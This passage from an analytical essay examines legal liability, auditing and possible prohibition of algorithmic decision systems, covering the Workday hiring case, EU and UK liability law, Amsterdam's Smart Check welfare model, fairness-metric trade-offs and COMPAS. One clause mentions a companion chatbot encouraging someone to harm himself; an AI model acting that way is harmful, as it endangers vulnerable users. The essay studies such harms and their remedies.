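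Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the company could be liable as the employers' agent. Mobley, who sued the company, alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some candidates, a job that human recruiters used to do. The judge dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let him argue that its software put older, Black and disabled applicants at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to.

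In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. In these rulings the court found the claims plausible and similar enough to hear together, but it did not decide whether the software is biased.

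A supplier's liability matters because a single employer sees only its own applicants. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same supplier's hiring filter, each firm hires 20 people a year, and the filter rejects an unfair share of older people at every firm. No firm has enough data to notice, and an applicant would have to sue all 1,000, but the supplier may have the records from every firm.

Courts can order companies to disclose records that outside auditors can't get. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features, whereas the researchers who searched for New York's bias audits couldn't find out which employers used such tools. Lawyers can also demand internal tests and emails, question staff under oath and ask employers how they set the filter. The court can penalize a company that destroys evidence, while an auditor who receives incomplete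 records may only be able to criticize the company in a footnote.

But disclosure is slow, and often the public never sees the results. Courts commonly require both sides to keep business secrets confidential, and if the parties settle, the evidence may stay in their lawyers' files. An applicant also needs a plausible case before a judge will order any disclosure. Mobley had the time stamp on an email and an unusually long run of rejections, but most applicants rejected by a filter have neither.

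### What European law changes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and directly addresses several of the problems that Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe.

A person who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

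These changes would help the family of someone encouraged to harm himself by a companion chatbot, but would do little for the woman whose payments were suspended. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination, which are the most likely harms from a fraud model, a credit score or a hiring filter. If the suspension made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim, but she would have to persuade a court that a fraud score can be unsafe in the same sense as a faulty car.

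The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. National law would have decided which losses counted, so some countries could have covered financial loss and discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

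Discrimination law still applies, and it already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Getting those facts is difficult. In a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although the employer's refusal to give her any information could count against it. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) recommends a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination in the UK, where equality law works in much the same way. This reform would add most to existing law if the burden shifted whenever an organisation had failed to measure how its system treats different groups.

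### Who should pay

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that gaps between laws and regulators will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Its summary of findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), attributes this to people not knowing enough about how organisations use AI to make decisions and lacking effective ways to challenge those decisions. The committee wants a new regulator that anyone could take a concern to. It also says that having a person in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. If that view became law, the city could no longer avoid the safeguards for automated decisions just because a member of its fraud team approves each suspension.

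British law also applies mostly when an organisation puts a system to use, so responsibility rests with deployers even before developers pass any liability on to them. For example, the city might have signed an indemnity, a promise to cover the software company's costs if a claimant sues. The claimant may not care who pays her, but a company that never pays has little reason to repair the model before it harms someone else. Indemnities are also disputed in American medicine. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's new proposal for dividing liability among doctors, hospitals and developers criticises suppliers' indemnity clauses.

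Developers shouldn't pay for everything, though. If the company advised the city to investigate only the top 2 per cent of scores and the city chose the top 10 per cent, the city caused most of the extra investigations. The committee proposes that everyone in the supply chain have a duty to check for risks, graded by their role and the seriousness of the risk. These duties are sensible, but a claimant could still spend years finding out which organisation had breached its duty. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that determining who controlled an AI system's output may be much harder than in ordinary software disputes. The claimant would be better off if she could recover the full amount from either the city or the company and leave them to divide the cost.

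The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by the legal industry, argued in a July 2026 statement that English private law can already resolve most disputes over harm from AI. It says victims have remedies in contract, negligence, product liability and defamation, among others (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). It also says developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*, 2026).

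The taskforce is probably right that judges could adapt these doctrines, and that may be enough for a business that has lost money through a supplier's faulty model. But the welfare claimant has no contract with the company, and English courts seldom award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, so the doctrine most likely to apply to her may give her nothing. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, even the taskforce expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes, and these are the hardest parts of a case for her to establish.

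Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments from the UK government. In the United States, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for people who have no contract with an AI developer to sue it (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

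### When only the statistics show the harm

Some harms can't be seen in any one person's case. Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights that automated decisions might each look broadly fair but form an unfair pattern across the whole group (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

Suppose the welfare model flags 6 per cent of a group of 5,000 claimants, or 300 people, and a fair model would have flagged 4 per cent, or 200. The bias has led to 100 extra investigations. If nobody can tell which 100, the chance that bias caused any particular person's investigation is

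100 / 300 ≈ 33 per cent.

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused her loss. The city has certainly harmed 100 of the 300, but each of them would fail that test if she sued alone, because the chance that she is one of the 100 is only one in three. On this reasoning, none of them could win unless the bias more than doubled the rate at which the model flags people.

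An expert could try to identify the 100 by running everyone's claims through a corrected model. But there may be several reasonable ways to correct it, and each could clear a different 100 people. A claimant has a strong case if all the corrected versions clear them, but if only some do, they must again argue about how likely it is that they were one of the 100.

A collective claim avoids part of this problem. A court can order the city to stop using the model without deciding whom it harmed. It could also divide damages equally among the claimants. If each investigation costs a claimant $900, the 100 investigations caused by the bias did $90,000 of damage, and the court could award each of the 300 people $300. The city would then pay for exactly the harm it did, but 200 people would receive money for investigations they would have faced anyway, and the other 100 would get a third of what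 they lost. That still seems better than letting the city pay nothing, but courts have been reluctant to award damages in this way. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, because data protection law required proof of damage for each person.

Individual claims can reveal details that averages hide, such as a mistake in one person's record, and a claimant can get her own payments back without waiting for thousands of others. But Robodebt shows how a government can limit the effect of individual victories by settling each case or accepting the loss, then continuing as before. Few people will pay an expert $20,000 to pursue $900, but 300 people could split that fee for about $67 each.

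For small losses, the city could pay a fixed sum to everyone it investigates and then clears, without requiring proof of causation. Paying the 490 honest people $200 each would cost $98,000 a year. Some would get too much and others too little, as with the flat Dutch payment, and anyone with larger losses should still be able to sue. But nobody would have to prove how the model worked, and the city would have a financial reason to make fewer false accusations. The city might instead leave cases open to avoid paying, so the scheme would need a deadline after which it had to pay unless an independent tribunal had agreed that the investigation should continue.

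## Harms that audits miss and the case for prohibition

Even if the hypothetical city met all six conditions, from notice to remedy, some claimants would still say that it shouldn't score them at all. Amsterdam ran a project open enough to test their objection.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been selecting them, and more than half of the investigations they prompted found no wrongdoing. An investigator can demand bank records or turn up at an applicant's home, and payments may be late in the meantime. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

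The city took unusual care. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find the fraud was disproportionate.

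The city first tested the model on past applications and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers too, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

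The developers then changed the training so that past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made serious errors counted for less, and similar cases with Western applicants counted for more. This almost removed the gap between the two groups. In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, in which the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023.

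The journalists say the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The city says on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city lists the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than staff do.

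### Two readings of the pilot

Smart Check can look like a success for scrutiny. The city tested for bias before and during live use, exposed a limited number of people to the model, and stopped when it couldn't show that the model was fair. Journalists could also check the city's work, although privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. They sent the city code to run and received only totals, an arrangement that Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes as a first. They found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, a bias the city had not looked for. The correction for nationality had made this bias worse.

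Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, draws the opposite lesson. He thinks the city used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts, and each smaller group would be harder to test. The pilot seemed to support his view, since the bias had moved to other people.

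The pilot is weaker evidence for either reading than it looks. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and half were men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22 per cent more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear nearly one time in five even if the model treated men and women alike. If it wrongly flagged twice as many women and twice as many men, the chance would fall below one in twenty. So the journalists' report of a gap and the city's description of its analysis as inconclusive could both be correct.

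Some of the model's faults also look repairable. More than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many applications, and Lighthouse Reports says a higher threshold could have fixed this. Officials wanted another 12 months. With the smaller numbers above, they would have needed about 3,500 women and 3,500 men for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, more than four times as many applicants as the pilot had. One failed attempt doesn't prove a fair model is impossible, but testing this in live use would have meant investigating more people with a model that might be discriminating against them. The city could have avoided some of that risk by repeating its earlier test, in which a flag had no consequences.

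### Which kind of fairness?

More data would not have told Amsterdam what to count as fair. The city chose to compare wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model, before the correction:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
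| False positive rate: share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Dutch applicants could complain that flags against them were more likely to be mistakes, while non-Dutch applicants with sound applications could complain that the model was much more likely to flag them. Both complaints would be accurate. An auditor with perfect access could confirm every number, but that wouldn't settle which complaint should count.

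The conflict comes from arithmetic. Suppose another city has 1,000 claimants in each of two districts, and 10 per cent of them commit fraud in the northern district and 20 per cent in the southern. The city's model has the same precision in both districts (50 per cent of the people it flags have committed fraud) and the same detection rate (it catches 60 per cent of the fraudsters).

In the north, the model catches 60 of the 100 fraudsters. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 60 of the 900 honest people, a false positive rate of 6.7 per cent. In the south, it catches 120 of the 200 fraudsters and flags 120 of the 800 honest people, a rate of 15 per cent. An honest person in the south is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation, even though the model catches 60 per cent of fraudsters and half of its flags are correct in both districts.

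Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of a group that commits fraud, PPV the precision, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of fraudsters the model misses. Among N people, the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of honest people flagged, and dividing by the number of honest people, N × (1 − p), gives

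FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 6.7 per cent in the north and 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6 = 15 per cent in the south. If two regions have equal precision and detection rates but different p, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model makes no false accusations or catches nobody.

The city could equalise the rates by flagging another 75 honest northerners, but that would raise the north's rate to 15 per cent and help nobody in the south. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that making predictions about criminal defendants less accurate can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate, but that courts would then detain unlucky defendants instead of the riskiest ones.

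Lighthouse Reports goes too far, though, when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, with every reduction in one kind of bias increasing another. The formula rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a city can still make all the gaps small. If the model's precision rose to 90 per cent in both districts, the false positive rates would fall to 0.7 and 1.7 per cent. An honest southerner would still be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged overall.

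### The COMPAS dispute

A famous case of this conflict had already arisen in American courts. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida, to show that both claims held. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. With those rates, and with equal precision and detection rates for both groups, the formula gives Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of White defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants, which widened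 the gap. Raising the cut-off for "high risk" did not remove the gap.

The recorded reoffending rates may be unfair for the same reason as the welfare model's records of past investigations. People counted as reoffending if police arrested them again, so part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent may come from policing. This weakens Northpointe's defence, because a score that predicts arrest equally well for both groups may still overstate how many crimes Black defendants commit.

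Scholars disagree about which measure matters. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers the measure meaningful, but only as a warning that something may be wrong with the whole process.

The choice should depend partly on what happens to people who are flagged. If each investigation delays an honest person's payment by 30 days, honest southerners in the example wait on average 2.5 days longer than honest northerners (the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the delay). False positives deserve a lot of weight in that case, but much less when a high score leads to an offer of help that people can decline.

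That is a decision about who should be harmed by mistakes, so elected councillors should make it before the audit starts, after hearing from claimants. Otherwise the auditor or the software company will make it for them. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, complained that the council learned of Smart Check only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot, after years of work. A council could still choose a measure that suits most voters and hurts a minority, so discrimination law has to limit its choice.

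### Harms outside the model

A model can pass every fairness test and still cause harm through the way people use it. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where judges began to consult risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more biased than the judges' own decisions. In response to the scores, judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. An auditor who tested only the scores would have missed this difference in how judges responded to them.

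She could have found it by following defendants through the whole process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does this for a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions, and says there is still little evidence of how public bodies' AI systems behave inside the organisations that use them. So wider audits can measure some of the harms that audits now miss.

Slow and collective harms are harder to audit. As Diakopoulos notes, some effects become visible only over a long period. Suppose people in the hypothetical city hear about the 490 investigations, and some who are entitled to benefits stop applying. The model's records cover only applicants, so its error rates might even improve. Researchers could detect the fall in applications with a survey, but they would struggle to separate the model's effect from those of a new form or a better job market.

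Fear is another harm that doesn't appear in a table of errors. Denmark uses an algorithm called Really Single to look for people who claim benefits for single people while living with a partner. Among other things, it checks for "unusual" living arrangements. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a person who told Amnesty International that being under investigation for benefit fraud was like "sitting at the end of the gun". People who fear a wrong accusation may suffer even if investigators eventually clear them. Interviews can establish that this happens, but they can't measure it for comparison with the money saved.

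Narayanan is also concerned about dignity. Some employers make applicants answer questions on camera for software to score, or play a game in which they decide when to pop a virtual balloon. He thinks this demeans people even if the software treats every race and sex alike. Employers use these tools mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as shop and call-centre work. A fairness audit compares people who faced the same system, so it can't detect that applicants for better-paid jobs usually don't have to face it.

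### Whether the tool works

Those applicants might accept the balloon game if it identified good workers. In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others described the "fallacy of AI functionality", the habit of assuming that a system works and arguing only about whether its use is ethical. A fairness audit can encourage this habit. A hiring tool that picked applicants by lottery would easily pass New York's bias audit, because its impact ratio would be close to 1 for every large group, but it would not help the employer find people who could do the job.

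Narayanan suspects that some real products are not much better. He knows of no supplier of such hiring tools that has let independent auditors check whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. The test is good evidence against Retorio, but it doesn't show how many other products have the same fault.

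From April 2027, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, will begin moving adults in the scheme to a new way of setting their budgets. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), an assessor will interview each person about 12 areas of life, using a modified version of the I-CAN questionnaire. Rules will then turn the answers, along with other information, into a sum of money. The department describes a structured interview and a calculation, not a machine-learning model, but a wrong formula could still leave someone without help to wash or eat.

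The department calls the method "independently validated", but Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool that will determine funding for 800,000 people. She relies on an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate, which are limited evidence against a questionnaire that has been in use for over 20 years.

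But the official documents don't settle the matter in the government's favour either. The Centre for Disability Studies' *I CAN v6 Support Needs Assessments FAQs* (2025) says that an ordinary I-CAN assessment is not the same as the one the NDIS will use, so evidence for the original may not apply to the modified version. In August 2026 the budget calculations were still being tested, and the department had not yet published them. The Centre will also help the scheme's agency study the new assessment over five years. It knows I-CAN well, but it isn't independent, because it developed the tool.

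Even a well-tested questionnaire could lead to a bad budget. Two assessors might agree that a woman needs help with washing, and the formula might give her 12 hours a week when she needs 20. If it underfunded everyone by the same proportion, an audit comparing groups would find no bias. To find out whether the method works, an independent reviewer would have to compare the budgets with the support people turn out to need.

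People in the scheme have asked for this kind of check. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* (2026), a summary of an earlier consultation, records that they wanted to know how computer systems would help set budgets and how people would oversee those systems. In *a new way of planning*, the NDIS promises that trained staff will approve every plan and that people can appeal to a tribunal. These protections are real, but a tribunal that hears one case at a time may be slow to notice a formula that is wrong for everybody.

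### The argument for refusing some uses

Wider audits and tests of whether a system works would catch many of these harms. The case for prohibition is that for some uses even these would not be enough. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Anyone who uses a prediction to take away a person's liberty, income or chance of work needs a strong justification.
2. The usual justification is that the system is accurate, fair and efficient.
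3. For some uses these claims are false, and redesigning the system won't make them true.
4. Some uses would wrong people even if the predictions were accurate.
5. An audit can't cure either problem, and a good result may make an unjustified system look acceptable.
6. Authorities should therefore refuse such uses, or at least forbid them until the people who want them have justified them.

Almost everybody accepts the first premise, and suppliers' own advertising supports the second. The third comes from *Against Predictive Optimization*, a paper by Angelina Wang, Narayanan and two colleagues about systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and base decisions on those predictions. They examined eight such systems, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all of them. For example, the data often measures something other than what the decision-maker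 cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. They conclude that developers should bear the burden of showing that a system does no harm, which is a more modest position than a general ban.

Narayanan also cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so bad that pretrial detention could be justified only for someone extremely likely to commit a serious crime. No existing risk score can identify such people. This is the best evidence for the third premise, though it concerns detention and does not apply to a delayed payment. The conclusion could also change if predictions became much better.

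Better predictions would not affect the fourth premise. Many philosophers of law think it wrong to jail a man for what he will probably do, however accurate the forecast, because this treats him as though he can't choose otherwise. De Zwart makes a similar objection to Smart Check, asking whether a city may use data on the past to judge how its citizens will behave. But the objection fits detention much better than welfare checks. Smart Check was used to look for errors in applications people had already submitted. An official could check for those by looking at a bank statement, and the answer didn't depend on the applicant's future choices.

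The fifth premise is the hardest to test. Suppliers of hiring software have used bias audits as publicity, but Narayanan concedes that nobody has shown whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

The EU has accepted some version of this argument. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several uses, including predicting solely from a profile or personality traits that a person will commit a crime, which would be wrong under the fourth premise. The Act also bans recognising workers' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Doubts about whether the technology works are a large part of the case for that ban. The Act still allows welfare and hiring systems.

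A ban still requires scrutiny, because someone has to discover that an employer is using a forbidden system. But it makes the discovery more useful, since a worker would need to prove only that the system reads emotions, not that it reads them unfairly. The word "solely" in the crime rule leaves a similar loophole to the one in New York's hiring law, because a police force could add another fact to the profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

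### Objections to a ban

Someone still has to decide which welfare applications to investigate. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city hardly treated it as one. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

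Cities have options besides models and caseworkers. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but was very intrusive. A city could also choose applications at random. If 3 per cent are fraudulent, it would have to investigate 1,000 people, 970 of them honest, to find 30 frauds. With a model whose flags were right 20 per cent of the time, it could find 30 frauds by investigating 150 people, 120 of them honest. Random selection singles nobody out as suspicious, but investigators would go through the bank records of 850 more honest people. Many claimants might reasonably prefer the model, provided that the 120 didn't always come from the same group.

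Human bias is also a stronger objection in some fields than in others. Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm helped decide whom to detain before trial. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. If real courts came close to that reduction in jailing, a ban would keep many people locked up. But Kentucky's judges did not respond to their scores as a simulated court would. Judges could also release more people without an algorithm, which Stevenson and Mayson's results would support.

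Refusing algorithms altogether would also give up useful ones. In October 2023, a month before Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, the city's executive opposed a ban in a letter that mentioned systems for checking parking payments and identifying people at risk of problem debts (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). De Zwart himself suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. If such a system makes a mistake, somebody gets an unnecessary letter, which is a good reason to allow it as long as the city doesn't later use the same list to look for fraud.

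Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, is unsure whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination is almost impossible, and that people can only really establish it after it has happened. She suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. The hypothetical city could start by rewriting the confusing form, which would cost much less than the roughly €500,000 Amsterdam estimates it spent on Smart Check.

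### Which systems each argument fits

The argument for prohibition is strongest when a system predicts a person's future conduct, the penalty is severe and the person can't prove the prediction wrong. Detention before trial fits, because a person in jail can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble. Sentencing is similar, so the Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence may have asked too narrow a question when it considered whether he could check his answers. Personality scores from video interviews are also good candidates for a ban, at least until a supplier shows that they predict job performance. Applicants would lose little from a ban, because a tool that doesn't work has no benefits.

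The objections are strongest for systems that offer help and for those that answer a question an official can quickly check. Australia's disability budgets are in the second group, but differ in that the scheme cannot run without some method of setting budgets. Banning the formula would return the decision to planners, whose inconsistency was one of the reasons for the reform. It makes more sense to delay the formula until outsiders have tested it.

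Welfare fraud models are the hardest case to decide. Being flagged can seriously harm someone, but an official can check the flag, and the alternatives also hurt honest people. The hypothetical city could settle part of the question with a trial. It would split new applications into three equal groups and choose which to investigate by caseworker judgment in one, by the model in another and at random in the third. In each group, it would count the honest people investigated for every fraud found. Claimants' representatives would agree in advance how much better the model had to be, and the city would have to give it up if the model fell short.
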